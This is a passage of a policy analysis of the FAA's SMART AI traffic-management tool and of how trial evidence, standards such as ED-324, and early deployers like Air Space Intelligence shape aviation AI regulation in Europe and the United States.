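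### The objections from lawmakers and staff

The lawmakers complained mainly that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports before the FAA began using SMART in one of the country's busiest airspaces. They also asked why the FAA chose Washington, where the January 2025 collision killed 67 people. The FAA may have chosen it partly because the command centre is nearby. But an area under strain has less margin for error, and people are most likely to make mistakes in their first weeks with a new tool.

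Several sources told the lawmakers that front-line staff had only a few days' notice of the launch, or none. If that is right, the first results came from people still learning the system. Too little training could make SMART look worse than it is, as with the adviser in Hah and colleagues' study, and could also make SMART riskier. Research supports the lawmakers' warning that overworked people tend to rely too much on automated recommendations. The FAA's argument that people check everything depends on them having time to do so.

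They also objected that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". Whether it could depends on the kind of AI it uses. A language model that wrote the recommendations could invent a closed runway or a storm. Software that only predicts traffic would more likely go wrong because of old data or unusual conditions. Duffy's "dumb AI" remark suggests the simpler kind, but it is not a technical description, and the lawmakers have asked the FAA which models SMART uses.

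Some criticism is about priorities. *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) reports critics' view that SMART won't solve the bigger problems with air traffic control, including the shortage of controllers, which the lawmakers also raised. It is fair to ask whether SMART is the best use of $875 million over 12 years, although a tool can be safe and useful without solving the staffing problem. The lawmakers also cited airline officials who doubted that the system was "ready to immediately transform flight operations".

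NATCA, the controllers' union, does not appear to have published a position on SMART. The accounts of staff concerns come mainly from members of Congress, so they don't establish the union's view. In their audit request, the lawmakers wrote that front-line staff "apparently had little to no input" into SMART's development. They also asked the FAA how it had consulted NATCA before the launch, when it had notified the union, and whether it had met its bargaining obligations.

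The answers directly affect controllers. If a manager accepts a reroute and a sector becomes overloaded, the controller has to deal with the traffic and may be blamed for what follows. Staff also need to know how much weight the FAA expects them to give the advice, because a recommendation is close to an instruction if they must justify refusing it.

The November letter also cites reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace of deployment. The FAA declined to comment to Reuters on the letter. If the reports are true, a lack of complaints from staff would be poor evidence that SMART is working well.

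The critics in Congress are Democrats and the administration is Republican, so some of the strong language on both sides is to be expected. The October letter cites no case in which SMART gave bad advice. The published evidence doesn't show that the system is unsafe, but it falls well short of what a sound trial would have to show to support national use. A pause would be easier to justify if the FAA has no signed safety assessment than if it has one it hasn't released.

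### Documents that would settle the dispute

Most of the disagreement is about facts that the FAA could establish from its own files. The lawmakers have already asked for many of these documents, and the FAA could release them with any sensitive details removed:

- The In-Service Decision, if the FAA made one. This is the formal approval to begin operational use, and would show who approved SMART, on what evidence, and whether anyone shortened the usual reviews to meet the September launch.
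- The signed safety risk management document, with its list of hazards and the rating for each. It should cover overloaded sectors and storm gaps that close after a reroute.
- The decision on whether SMART counts as high-impact AI under the White House memorandum, with the required tests and impact assessment, or the written reasons for not doing them.
- The evaluation plan as it stood on 21 September, including the measures, the standard for success and who would judge it.
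- The validation data that the FAA relied on when it expanded SMART on 10 November.
- A record of each of the 180 flights, showing the planned, recommended and actual routes and how the FAA calculated the saving.
- The full log of recommendations, including those that people rejected or later overrode, and their reasons.
- Counts of overloaded sectors, holding, diversions and changes of route around storms, for comparable days with and without SMART's advice.
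- Training records and the notices sent to staff, together with the FAA's correspondence with NATCA and a statement from the union itself.
- The final findings on the ground stop, and SMART's own data log from that afternoon.

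## How trial data become rules, and how rules are revised

Suppose the two-sector trial finds that controllers caught 95 percent of planted errors when they began using the adviser but only 88 percent a year later, and that a refresher day in the simulator brought the rate back to 95 percent. A regulator might want every provider with a similar tool to run that refresher. Europe and the United States would handle the finding through different procedures, some of which give outsiders little chance to challenge it.

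### The European route

The finding would first affect the approval of the trial provider's own system. The national authority could make a yearly refresher a condition of approving the change, and EASA could write limits on the adviser's use into the equipment certificate. The evidence is most detailed at this stage because the authority can ask for the logs. But the condition binds only one provider, and other providers may never see the data behind it. EASA also sets one-off conditions for aircraft. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that the agency had worked on special conditions for large aeroplanes, and that early in 2026 it might certify an AI system for detecting other traffic.

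To require the refresher everywhere, EASA would have to open a rulemaking task, normally one already in its safety plan. Its rulemaking procedure, *Management Board Decision 01-2022* (2022), obliges it to base rules on "evidence and sound analysis" and to assess their impact in proportion to what is at stake. A good trial would let EASA compare the cost of a refresher day with the number of errors it prevents. If EASA can't identify the impacts clearly beforehand, it may settle for confirming that a problem exists and weighing benefits and drawbacks in general terms. EASA planned only a "light" impact assessment for its AI rules, according to their terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*.

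Anyone can comment on a public proposal. EASA must show commenters its draft supporting material, publish their comments or a summary, and explain how it considered them. Outside experts and companies that help with the drafting must declare their interests beforehand. A controllers' union could object, for example, that the fall from 95 to 88 percent came from only twenty people. EASA might mark that comment "noted", its standard term when it acknowledges a comment but sees no need to change the text. EASA can also limit consultation if it has good reason to expect no "new actionable insight", or if its advisory bodies agree.

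After the consultation, EASA would probably split the requirement into a duty and the practical details of meeting it. It would ask whether member states hold substantially different views, then send the duty to the Commission as an opinion. The duty would become binding once the Commission adopted it. EASA's executive director can adopt the practical details alone, as a means of compliance. The latest changes to Regulation 2017/373 are following the Commission route. EASA proposed them in 2025 and published its response to comments in July 2026, in *Regular update of the air traffic management / air navigation services rules* (2026), alongside the related opinion.

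The law might therefore require only that controllers remain able to spot errors in automated advice. The means of compliance might specify one simulator day a year, with ten planted errors and a pass mark of 90 percent. The trial's figures would go in the non-binding text, which most providers would follow anyway and which EASA can change without going back to the Commission.

### The American routes

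In the United States, a new rule for airlines or manufacturers normally has to go through notice and comment. The FAA publishes a proposal with its reasons, takes comments from anyone, and must answer the significant ones when it issues the final rule. People harmed by the rule can then ask a court to overturn it, for example by arguing that the FAA ignored important evidence.

Rulemaking takes years even when Congress wants it done quickly. After the Washington collision, the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee drafted a bill on collision-avoidance equipment for aircraft, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7613* (2026). It would give the FAA 45 days to set up a rulemaking committee, the committee a year to report, and the FAA up to 18 months after that to publish a proposal. The final rule would follow within another year, almost four years after the bill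 became law. The committee would include airlines, equipment makers and the controllers' union, with an NTSB expert as an observer. Much of the argument over evidence would therefore take place before the public saw a proposal.

The FAA could add a refresher to its own controllers' training much faster. The ATO would draft a change to an internal order, document the safety risk, obtain AOV's approval where necessary and negotiate with NATCA over working conditions. That speed helps if a trial has exposed a dangerous habit. But an airline or an outside statistician would have no right to see the data or object before the order took effect. Federal law lets people with a substantial interest challenge some FAA orders in an appeals court, but an instruction to the agency's own staff often won't qualify. Congress and its auditors can ask questions, usually afterwards, as lawmakers are doing with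 SMART.

| Route | Where trial data enter | Who can contest them |
|---|---|---|
| EU approval of one project | Provider's safety argument; certification file | The reviewing authority; the applicant, if refused |
| Binding EU rule | Impact assessment and public proposal | Anyone, through comments; member states |
| EU means of compliance | The same proposal, or an industry standard | Anyone consulted; later, a provider that can justify another method |
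| US public rule | Committee report and public proposal | Anyone, through comments; affected parties, in court |
| FAA internal order | The ATO's safety risk documents | AOV; NATCA, through bargaining; Congress, usually afterwards |

The FAA could still choose to publish a draft order and its supporting data for comment. It should do so for the first AI tools, because those orders will influence how it judges later tools.

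### The joint committee on machine learning

Regulators often leave technical detail to industry standards. A joint committee is developing the main standard for machine learning in aviation. It combines EUROCAE's working group WG-114 with the G-34 committee of SAE International, a US-based engineering standards body. The two groups have worked together since 2019, with members from industry, aviation authorities and universities. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists chairs from Airbus and Thales. The FAA is a full member of EUROCAE.

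The committee is writing a single standard for both aircraft and ground systems, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Nobody can trace a trained model's internal settings to written requirements, so the standard would set objectives for how developers specify, train and test the model and manage its data.

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from SAE International and EUROCAE on a draft of the standard, limits the first issue to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers and then stays fixed. Training an adviser on controllers' past decisions, as was done for one of those in the JARVIS trial, would qualify, but training one by trial and error would not. Developers also couldn't use the standard for functions above a middle level of criticality, which is level C on the scale from A to E for airborne software, or its rough equivalents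 on the ground. If a hazard analysis put an adviser above that level, its supplier would need another way to show that the model was sound.

The first issue of the standard also excludes human factors and information security. It could therefore support a claim that a supplier had built the adviser's model properly, but not that controllers would catch its mistakes. It also won't set the missing limits on error rates, because developers would take their performance requirements from the safety assessment of the whole system.

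The standard, ED-324, is late. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments from anyone, including non-members who registered, from 1 August to mid-September. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. In early December, EUROCAE still listed ED-324 as a draft due on 31 December, with a meeting scheduled for the 7th. A study of what the standard would need for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

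EASA can give a published standard regulatory force by naming it in a decision as a means of compliance. According to its *Rulemaking explained*, EASA published an update to its drone material on 20 November 2026 that included a EUROCAE standard for data on restricted zones. EUROCAE's *Technical Work Programme* (2025) describes how industry and standards bodies together "effectively write the AMC", the acceptable means of compliance. The FAA also accepts outside standards. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards*, reports that in November it accepted updated standards for small aeroplanes, covering matters such as stall behaviour and electrical systems. Congress can also write a standard into law, as the collision-avoidance bill would do with one from RTCA.

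A regulator can adopt another body's work with little new public debate. JARUS, a group of aviation authorities, revised its method for assessing the risk of drone flights after users commented on how it worked in practice. EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) explains that EASA consulted only its advisory bodies before adopting the new version, because JARUS had already consulted the public. If EASA treated ED-324 the same way, outsiders' main chance to comment would have been those six weeks in 2025, before anyone could test the draft against results from SMART. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) calls for more openness in the bodies writing the EU's general AI standards, and the same concern applies to aviation's separate committees.

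### Remote towers: from trials to guidance

Camera-based towers are a useful precedent because they also changed how controllers get their information. SESAR, Europe's air traffic research programme, tested them before EASA wrote its current guidance. SESAR's *Validation Plan (VALP) for Single Remote Tower* (2012) set safety objectives and hypotheses for the trials. Its *Single airport remote tower contextual note* later presented the results as conclusive enough to justify industrialising the concept. That is a lower standard than the one for approving its use at a particular airport. SESAR put its regulatory recommendations in a separate document.

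EASA's *Guidance Material on remote aerodrome air traffic services* (2023) is the third issue. In its explanatory note, EASA says it drew on a rulemaking group, research such as SESAR's, work by a EUROCAE committee, and experience from towers already in use. EASA began the task in December 2019, consulted the public in May 2022, and adopted the text in March 2023.

This update changed no binding rule. EASA's *NPA 2022-02 (B)* (2022) marks the milestones for an opinion to the Commission and a new law as "n/a", and there was no impact assessment. EASA says in a presentation that it deliberately kept remote towers under the same rules as conventional ones. This gives providers flexibility, but EASA acknowledges that it also requires a high level of competence from providers and national authorities.

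Outsiders couldn't check all the data behind the guidance. EASA had surveyed how organisations were introducing remote towers, and GdF, the German air traffic control union, asked it to publish the results. EASA replied "noted" and described the results as an internal working document for itself and the rulemaking group, so the group's members could use evidence that other commenters never saw. The survey may well have supported the guidance, but regulators elsewhere can't reuse it.

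### Drone data in the United Kingdom

The UK CAA now collects data from drone flights while it is still developing policy. Its *CAP 3266 Test & Evaluation Annual Report 2025-2026* lists six "sandbox" projects in temporarily reserved airspace, run by Airspection, Amazon, Matternet, the police air service NPAS, Snowdonia Aerospace Centre and Wing. Another 11 operators supply data or have agreed to. They fly in "atypical air environments", where crewed aircraft are unlikely to be, such as close to a building or railway line.

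The data go to teams working on five subjects, including the radio links that control drones and the equipment that helps them avoid other aircraft. The test team works with these policy teams to make sure they can use the data to answer their questions. It is better to do this than to collect whatever an operator records and look for a use later. The CAA is also building an analysis tool that it expects to cut turnaround from weeks to days or even hours.

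CAP 3266 names no binding rule that has changed as a result. The team's main policy publication so far, CAP 3145, gives test sites a quicker route to authorisation, initially for fairly low-risk flights. The CAA has revised it once to widen its scope and has approved four sites. UK CAA's *Airspace Modernisation* (2026) reports policy updates in 2025 on several subjects the data are relevant to, but it is unclear how much the flights influenced them. A binding rule could come later, since the government has asked the CAA to study a possible UK-wide requirement for aircraft to carry equipment that makes them electronically visible to one another.

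The CAA could use the same approach for AI in air traffic control by making data sharing a condition of any trial it supports. Voluntary sharing is less reliable because an operator whose trial goes badly can stop cooperating.

### A dataset that another regulator could use

Neither precedent appears to have produced a dataset that an outside analyst could rerun from the beginning. For an AI adviser, a reusable dataset would contain at least the following:

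| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Definitions | The exact rule for counting each event, written as code that anyone can run |
| Exposure | Hours and traffic levels with and without the tool, including quiet periods |
| Raw logs | Radar tracks, the tool's inputs, every proposal and every response, with times |
| Failures | Abandoned sessions, data faults, shifts with the tool switched off, trials that ended early |
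| Versions | The software and settings behind each proposal |
| People | A code for each controller, with experience and training but no name |
| Protocol | The plan before the first session, with later changes dated |

The definitions need to be written as code because small differences in wording can change the result. In Hah and colleagues' study, the same simulator runs showed either a modest or a large fall in alerts, depending on which alerts were counted. A regulator that has the raw tracks can apply a different definition without asking for a new trial.

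A useless tool can look effective if providers don't submit unfavourable trial results. Suppose ten providers each test an adviser that has no effect on alerts, and each records about 32 alerts with it and 32 without. Chance alone will make some results look good and others bad. If the four providers with the worst results don't submit them, the remaining six will show an average fall in alerts of about 14 percent. A regulator can prevent this by registering every trial before it starts and asking providers about any results they don't submit.

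Recording which version of the system produced each result matters just as much. Suppose the old version of an adviser made ten bad proposals in its first 4,000, or one in 400, and the new version made two in the next 6,000, or one in 3,000. The combined rate of 12 in 10,000, or about one in 830, describes neither version, and a rule based on it would be too lenient for the old one and too harsh for the new one.

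Releasing all the trial data publicly would be unwise because, in a group of twenty controllers, colleagues could identify someone from their shift times, even without a name. The authority could instead keep the data on a secure system where approved analysts run their own code and take away only summary results. The supplier shouldn't have a veto over who gets access. Part of the data should stay sealed even from suppliers, because if a developer trained a new model on the whole archive, none of it could be used to test that model fairly.

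### Software updates that need new evidence

A provider could change the adviser dozens of times after approval. A full trial for each change would discourage useful fixes, but a supplier that could change anything freely might soon be running a product that nobody had tested. A rule could match the evidence to the change:

| Change | Evidence before use |
|---|---|
| A fix that alters no proposals when the team replays archived traffic | The replay results |
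| Retraining on newer data | A replay, expert review of changed proposals, and a period in shadow mode |
| A new input or different timing of the advice | The same, plus simulator sessions with controllers |
| A new kind of advice, or more authority for the tool | A new trial |

Suppose the team replays 15,000 archived situations and the retrained model gives a different proposal in 2 percent of them, or 300. Experts review all 300 and find no bad ones. By the rule of three, at most about 1 percent of changed proposals are bad, so the update adds at most about one bad proposal in 5,000 overall. A random sample of all the new model's proposals would need 15,000 to give the same assurance.

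This works only if the archive resembles future traffic. As with successive tools, the team should also compare every update with the version the authority originally approved.

### Drift

An adviser can get worse even if nobody changes its software. If an airline replaces its fleet with aircraft that climb more slowly, for example, the model still predicts the old climb rates, and some of its proposals leave too little room between aircraft. Developers call such changes drift. In its September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA suggests asking applicants how they will detect drift and falling performance after deployment, but it presents this as a question for discussion and sets no limits.

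Counting bad proposals is a slow way to detect drift. At 40 proposals a day, an adviser whose error rate tripled from one in 1,000 to three in 1,000 would make about 11 bad proposals in three months instead of four. Prediction errors reveal drift sooner because they can be measured on every climbing flight. If these errors have a standard deviation of 600 feet a minute and 200 flights climb through the two sectors each day, the daily average has a standard error of about 42 feet a minute. A lasting shift of 150 feet a minute would stand out within days. Flights on the same day share weather, so the team should wait for several bad days before attributing the shift to the model.

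Controllers' behaviour can also drift. They may accept more proposals as they grow used to the adviser, or keep ignoring a type of proposal that used to be wrong and no longer is. The provider should therefore keep planting errors in refresher sessions for as long as the adviser is in use.

### Triggers for withdrawal

A stopping rule that works for a trial can cause too many false alarms in national use. The rule for the two sectors, which requires a pause at four last-minute alerts in a month, has a 19 percent chance of causing a false alarm in a year. If a provider applied it to 40 pairs of sectors under the same conditions, it could expect false alarms to pause seven or eight pairs each year. A local alarm should therefore lead to a prompt review, while the national total should have its own, firmer limit.

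At the trial's rate of two alerts per 1,000 sector-hours, 80 sectors would have about 78 alerts a month. With a monthly limit of 105, chance alone would bring the total to the limit in about 2 percent of years. If the adviser raised alerts by half, the total would reach the limit in the first month about seven times in eight. Storms make alerts cluster, so the real limit would need to be somewhat higher, and it should rise and fall with seasonal traffic.

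The approval should also carry over the trial's rules on which single events suspend the adviser at once and who may restart it.

Withdrawing the adviser can also be dangerous. After several years, controllers may handle more traffic with it than they could safely handle without it. If an authority switched it off overnight without lowering traffic limits, the new risk could be larger than the one removed. Every approval should include a withdrawal plan with lower traffic limits, based on recent tests of how much traffic controllers can manage without the adviser.

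### Revising the rule itself

The refresher rule may also be wrong. Perhaps controllers at other providers don't lose the skill, or one day a year isn't enough to maintain it. EASA's procedure requires a plan to monitor whether a rule is meeting its objectives, or an explanation of why there is no such plan. For the refresher, EASA could ask providers to test half their controllers just before the yearly session and half just after. If both groups caught about 95 percent of planted errors, EASA could try a longer interval.

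Figures from the first trials should have an expiry date. Otherwise, a number based on twenty controllers might stay in force for decades just because everyone has built their training around it. EASA could set the 90 percent pass mark for three years and renew it only after reviewing new data. Because the figure would be in a means of compliance, EASA could change it by its own decision. The FAA could do the same with an order, though it should publish its reasons.

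### Keeping a human-only baseline

Once every controller uses the adviser, a provider can no longer easily measure what it adds. It could switch the adviser off for a few sessions and compare, but, as in a crossover trial, controllers' lost practice would then count as a benefit of the adviser. Suppose the provider measures how many minutes ahead controllers resolve conflicts:

| | Without the adviser | With the adviser | Apparent gain |
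|---|---|---|---|
| During the trial | 6.0 min | 7.0 min | 1.0 min |
| Five years later | 5.2 min | 6.5 min | 1.3 min |

The adviser seems more useful than before, but service with it is now half a minute slower. The decline is visible only by comparison with the original 6.0 and 7.0 minutes, and that comparison is fair only if the traffic and the measurement method have stayed the same.

The provider should therefore record a baseline before the rollout, using simulator scenarios that it then keeps sealed. It should also keep a working copy of the simulator, because a newer version might move aircraft differently and change the result. The conflict alerts should stay on, as in the trial.

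Periodic sessions without the adviser would then show how human performance changes. Each year, a large provider could pick 50 controllers at random and have them work some of the sealed scenarios, with the call signs changed. If controllers' average lead times have a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes, comparing two samples of 50 would detect a true fall from 6.0 to 5.2 minutes about three times in four. The sessions would also give controllers practice and show what traffic limits to use if the adviser failed or had to be withdrawn.

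Controllers know when they are in a simulator and may concentrate harder there. Having them work without the adviser for short periods in quiet live traffic would be more realistic, but it wouldn't show what happens in a busy sector. The provider could also leave a few randomly chosen sectors without the adviser for the first two years. That is easy to justify while nobody knows whether the adviser improves safety, but harder if evidence shows that it does.

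If trainees learn to control traffic before they first use the adviser, their exam results provide another human-only comparison each year, one that de-skilling on the job can't affect. These results can't replace those of experienced controllers, because trainees are novices and the course may change. But a training college that introduced the adviser from the first week would lose this measure as well, and its graduates would never have worked without the tool they are supposed to check.

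All these measures take controllers away from live traffic, which is difficult for a provider that is short of staff. The authority should still make them a condition of the first approval and require the provider to record the baseline before it introduces the adviser in the last sectors.

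## How early deployers can shape the standard, and what limits them

An early deployer is a company or service provider that puts an AI tool into operation before standards for it exist. It can influence those standards without trying to. For example, the provider that records the first human-only baseline decides how to record it, and later companies may have to meet figures from that provider's sectors. Some influence is useful because regulators need operating experience. It does harm when a rule fits the first product better than the safety need and keeps out tools that are just as safe.

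### Six sources of influence

If only one supplier has run a trial, a regulator that needs a pass mark for catching planted errors will probably use that supplier's figure, even if it came from only twenty controllers who liked the tool. A number in a draft rule that nobody outside the company can recalculate would be a warning sign. The regulator can test the number by setting aside the supplier's data and checking what other evidence supports it.

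A supplier can also gain by choosing which measure is used. A company whose adviser acts early will favour lead time, while one whose adviser stays silent until the last few minutes will favour a count of interruptions. Both measures are reasonable, so the choice alone is weak evidence that it was self-serving. Stronger evidence would be that the company changed its main measure after seeing results, or tracked a second measure and didn't report it to the regulator.

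Companies supply many of the experts who write technical standards. The joint committee on machine learning limited its first standard to supervised learning, which suits companies that sell such tools and leaves developers of reinforcement-learning advisers waiting. But the committee may have started with supervised learning because it was the easier technique. An outsider would need the drafting history to tell influence from expertise, including who proposed each limit, who objected, and whether anyone answered the objections on technical grounds.

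Once a regulator accepts the first supplier's test method as a means of compliance, later suppliers can either use it or pay to justify another. Suppose that over five years all twenty suppliers use the accepted method. They may do so because it is good, but if six of them first proposed alternatives and gave up after a year of questions, the method has become compulsory in practice. Authorities should therefore record abandoned proposals as well as refusals.

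A company that runs the platform holding everyone's data can affect how well its rivals' tools perform. The FAA already shares flow data with industry. According to the FAA's *What is the TFMData Service?*, the feed of traffic restrictions, changes and cancellations refreshes every 15 minutes. If a rival's tool had only that feed while the platform company's tool received each change at once, the rival's tool might recommend a route that traffic managers had closed ten minutes earlier. It would look worse even if its software were better. Differences in the delay, detail or price of the data each company gets would be evidence of such an advantage.

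Finally, a regulator that has bought a product, announced it and trained staff to use it has its own reasons to want it to succeed, even without outside pressure. The clearest sign of this bias would be a double standard, such as demanding a year of shadow data for another company's tool but not for the one it bought.

### Research on capture and first movers

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. The usual explanation is that the gains are concentrated and the costs are spread out. If a rule earns one supplier $50 million and costs each of 500 million passengers ten cents, only the supplier has enough at stake to hire lawyers.

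Later researchers have warned against diagnosing regulatory capture too readily. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2013) ask for evidence that a rule departs from the public interest, that the departure favours the industry, and that the industry acted to cause it. These conditions are hard to meet, and an early deployer could have considerable influence on a standard without meeting them.

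*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examined about 90 US rules on toxic air pollution. It found that industry supplied roughly four-fifths of the public comments and dominated the informal contacts before the regulator published its proposals. This unequal access doesn't prove that the resulting rules were bad. An AI standard for air traffic control would probably attract even fewer participants from outside industry, because fewer people understand the subject.

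The evidence on standards committees is firmer. In *An empirical study on the determinants of essential patent claims in compatibility standards*, Bekkers, Bongard and Nuvolari (2011) compared patents that companies had declared essential to a mobile phone standard with similar patents that they had not. Patents with more technical merit were more likely to be declared essential, but the owner's involvement in writing the standard mattered more. Patents matter less in aviation standards, so involvement may have a weaker effect there.

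Studies disagree about whether regulators review first movers faster than later entrants. Carpenter and colleagues (2010), in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, found that the US drug regulator tended to approve the first drugs for a disease faster than later ones. They showed that this can happen without regulatory capture, because the first treatment meets the greatest need. Ariel Dora Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found the opposite for high-risk medical devices. The first device of a kind spent 34 percent longer in review than the next ones, or about seven months, and review times fell once the regulator published objective guidelines.

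An AI adviser looks more like the medical devices, because the authority has to work out how to judge the first one. The first supplier could therefore lose time during approval but gain afterwards, if the authority's guidelines follow that supplier's design. Nobody appears to have measured either effect for air traffic control tools.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is the best-known recent case of a company knowing much more about a safety-critical system than the regulator approving it. Since 2009 Boeing had run a unit of its own employees who checked compliance on the FAA's behalf. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to this unit, and by late 2016 had delegated 79 of 91.

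One new feature was MCAS, software that pushed the nose down in certain conditions. Boeing first presented it to the FAA as a modest change to an existing system. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and increased how far one activation could move the horizontal stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Key FAA engineers did not fully understand the change. In 2018 and 2019, on each of two flights, false readings from a single sensor activated MCAS repeatedly. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

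Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted activation within about four seconds. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's 2020 investigation found that one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. The committee also cited an internal survey in which 39 percent of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA reported undue pressure.

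The case for an AI adviser would rest on a similar assumption, for example that controllers catch 95 percent of its bad proposals. If the supplier's later tests showed that controllers caught only 85 percent, and only the supplier knew, the authority would approve a service with three times as many uncaught bad proposals as it expected.

The comparison is imperfect because delegation concerns whether a product meets existing rules, while an early deployer may influence rules that don't exist yet. The FAA had also delegated certification work for decades and couldn't check every part of every aircraft itself. Congress's December 2020 reform kept delegation but restricted it for new safety-critical features until the FAA has reviewed the assumptions about how people will respond. That is a sensible model for AI tools, because the supplier can keep doing most of the testing while the authority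 checks the assumptions most likely to be wrong.

### Air Space Intelligence and the FAA's flow platform

Air Space Intelligence (ASI) is a possible case because it is building both a national data platform and SMART, an AI tool that runs on it. The FAA's *Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS)* page describes the platform as the replacement for the agency's current system for balancing traffic against capacity. FMDS will combine flight plans, airline schedules and live positions to predict congestion hours ahead. FedScoop's *FAA brings on AI, software partner for ATC modernization* (2026) reports that ASI will build SMART within FMDS and expected to deploy both fully within 24 months of the June award.

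The FAA wanted a new platform years before it chose ASI. Its *Flow Management Data & Services (FMDS) Program Overview* (2022) listed the old system's ageing technology, expensive maintenance and missed reliability targets. An earlier version of the FAA's FMDS page described the scope as equivalent to the requirements already set for the old system, so ASI probably had little say in what the core platform must do. But AVweb's *FAA Picks ASI For Air Traffic Management Software* describes SMART as an added capability, so the old requirements may give the FAA little to judge it against.

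ASI also faced competition. The FAA (2025) opened a vendor challenge for FMDS in September 2025, and OrangeSlices AI's *ASI beats out 11 to win $876M FAA Flow Management Data* (2026) reports 12 bidders. A notice listed by SamSearch (2025) barred support contractors from joining a competing team if they might help evaluate the entries. HigherGov lists a fixed-price contract awarded by "full and open competition after exclusion of sources", a label used when the buyer first rules out at least one source. It is unclear which source the FAA ruled out, or why.

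In the spring, Travel Tomorrow reported that the three companies working on the SMART tool were competing, with a first version expected in 2027. By June, SMART was part of ASI's contract and due to start by autumn. ASI's version may have been the best and most advanced, but outsiders can't tell without a published comparison.

Air Space Intelligence's *ASI Selected by FAA to Modernize the National Airspace System* (2026) describes the company's technology as already supporting live operations at major US airlines. Sharing a supplier could help everyone, since airlines and the FAA would plan from compatible predictions. It could also favour ASI's customers if the routes they request fit SMART's predictions better and traffic managers accept more of them. There is no evidence of such a bias, but the FAA could check for it by comparing route acceptance rates for airlines that use ASI's software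 and airlines that don't.

ASI would be hard to replace. Its contract could run until 2038, and by then many traffic managers may never have used another system. Pawlyk (2026), in *DOT awards AI contract for air traffic control modernization*, quotes the company describing the project as "an entire new central nervous system" for US airspace, though as the winning bidder it has reason to promote the project.

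The FAA may also become a part-owner of ASI, its air traffic AI contractor. *FAA Seeks Ownership Stake in Air Traffic AI Contractor* (Ryan, 2026) and *FAA Seeks Ownership Stake in ATC Contractor ASI* (Daleo, 2026) both rely on POLITICO's account of one internal document. The document describes a term sheet for an equity stake and discussions about a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a price fixed in advance. The term sheet expires at the end of 2026. The two sides had not finalised a deal by mid-October, and neither commented. According to Ryan, a deal would be the first known arrangement of its kind for the FAA.

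Days later ASI announced it had raised $325 million at a valuation of $3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Air Space Intelligence Raises $325 Million at $3 Billion Valuation* (2026). Suppose a warrant let the FAA buy 5 percent of the company at that valuation. If ASI's value rose to $5 billion, the FAA could make $100 million. If bad news about SMART kept the value below $3 billion, the warrant would not be worth using. The FAA would therefore have a financial interest in a product whose safety it oversees. The best argument for a stake is that it would give taxpayers part of a gain their contract helped to create.

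| Source of influence | What is known | What is not known |
|---|---|---|
| Trial data | The FAA has published one main result for SMART | Whether the FAA or ASI calculated it, and who may use the logs |
| Measures | The result covers time and fuel | Who chose them, and when |
| Committees | Nothing specific to ASI | Whether its staff help to write AI standards |
| Means of compliance | No FAA rule appears to adopt SMART's methods | Whether the FAA will judge later tools by them |
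| Data platform | ASI is building the platform and the tool | What data rivals will get, and how quickly |
| Invested regulator | The FAA buys, runs and oversees SMART, and has reportedly sought a stake | Whether a deal will follow, and whether it would affect a safety decision |

ASI is well placed to shape a standard, but there is no public evidence that it has done so. By Carpenter and Moss's test, this cannot be called capture today, because there is no rule yet to compare with the public interest and nothing published suggests that the company tried to skew one in its favor.

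### The case for early deployers

Going first is expensive. Suppose the first supplier of a conflict-resolution adviser spends $20 million on trials and on working out with the authority how to judge them. A second supplier uses the accepted method and spends $5 million. If the authority also gave the second supplier all of the first one's data, the first might have done better to wait. If every company waited, there would be no data. The first supplier also takes the public criticism, as ASI has from Congress.

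Rules written without operating experience can be unworkable. EASA suggests dividing a tool's operating conditions into boxes and checking the data in each, which is impractical when there are ten billion boxes. Sometimes only daily use reveals a fault. In some encounters, an earlier version of the collision-avoidance equipment on airliners told pilots to "adjust vertical speed". Regulators learned of the problem from airlines that already had the equipment, where monitoring of real flights showed that some pilots adjusted it the wrong way. The next version, 7.1, replaced the phrase with "level off".

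Strict standards can improve safety even when the company asking for them has a commercial motive. A supplier that has already built a simulator to test whether controllers catch planted errors might lobby for yearly tests, knowing that its rivals would struggle to afford them. But if controllers' ability to catch errors fades within a year, the tests are worth having. The authority should ask whether a requirement would reveal dangerous faults in other suppliers' designs as well. A yearly test with planted errors would, but a requirement to display advice in the first supplier's format probably wouldn't.

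These are good reasons to welcome early deployers and pay them fairly. They don't justify letting one company's design define safety for everyone else.

### Two standards for the same kind of tool

Suppose EASA has two draft standards for AI advisers introduced after the one in the two-sector trial. Under the first, EASA would replay 3,000 archived conflicts and require a new tool to give the same advice as the trial's tool at least 90 percent of the time. Under the second, it would allow the new tool at most four bad proposals in those conflicts, then have controllers use the tool in a simulator and require that separation and workload be no worse than in the human-only baseline.

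The first tool tends to propose turns and makes three bad proposals in the 3,000 conflicts. Four companies later submit designs. Suppose controllers do at least as well with the last three of these as without any adviser.

| Later design | Same advice as the first tool | Conflicts with bad advice | Agreement standard | Separation and workload standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close imitation with some new faults | 95% | 60 | Pass | Fail |
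| Stops climbs and descents where the first tool turns aircraft | 62% | 3 | Fail | Pass |
| Stays silent unless the controller hasn't acted 8 minutes ahead | 30% | 1 | Fail | Pass |
| Shows every conflict-free turn and level, with no single proposal | No score | 2 | Fail | Pass |

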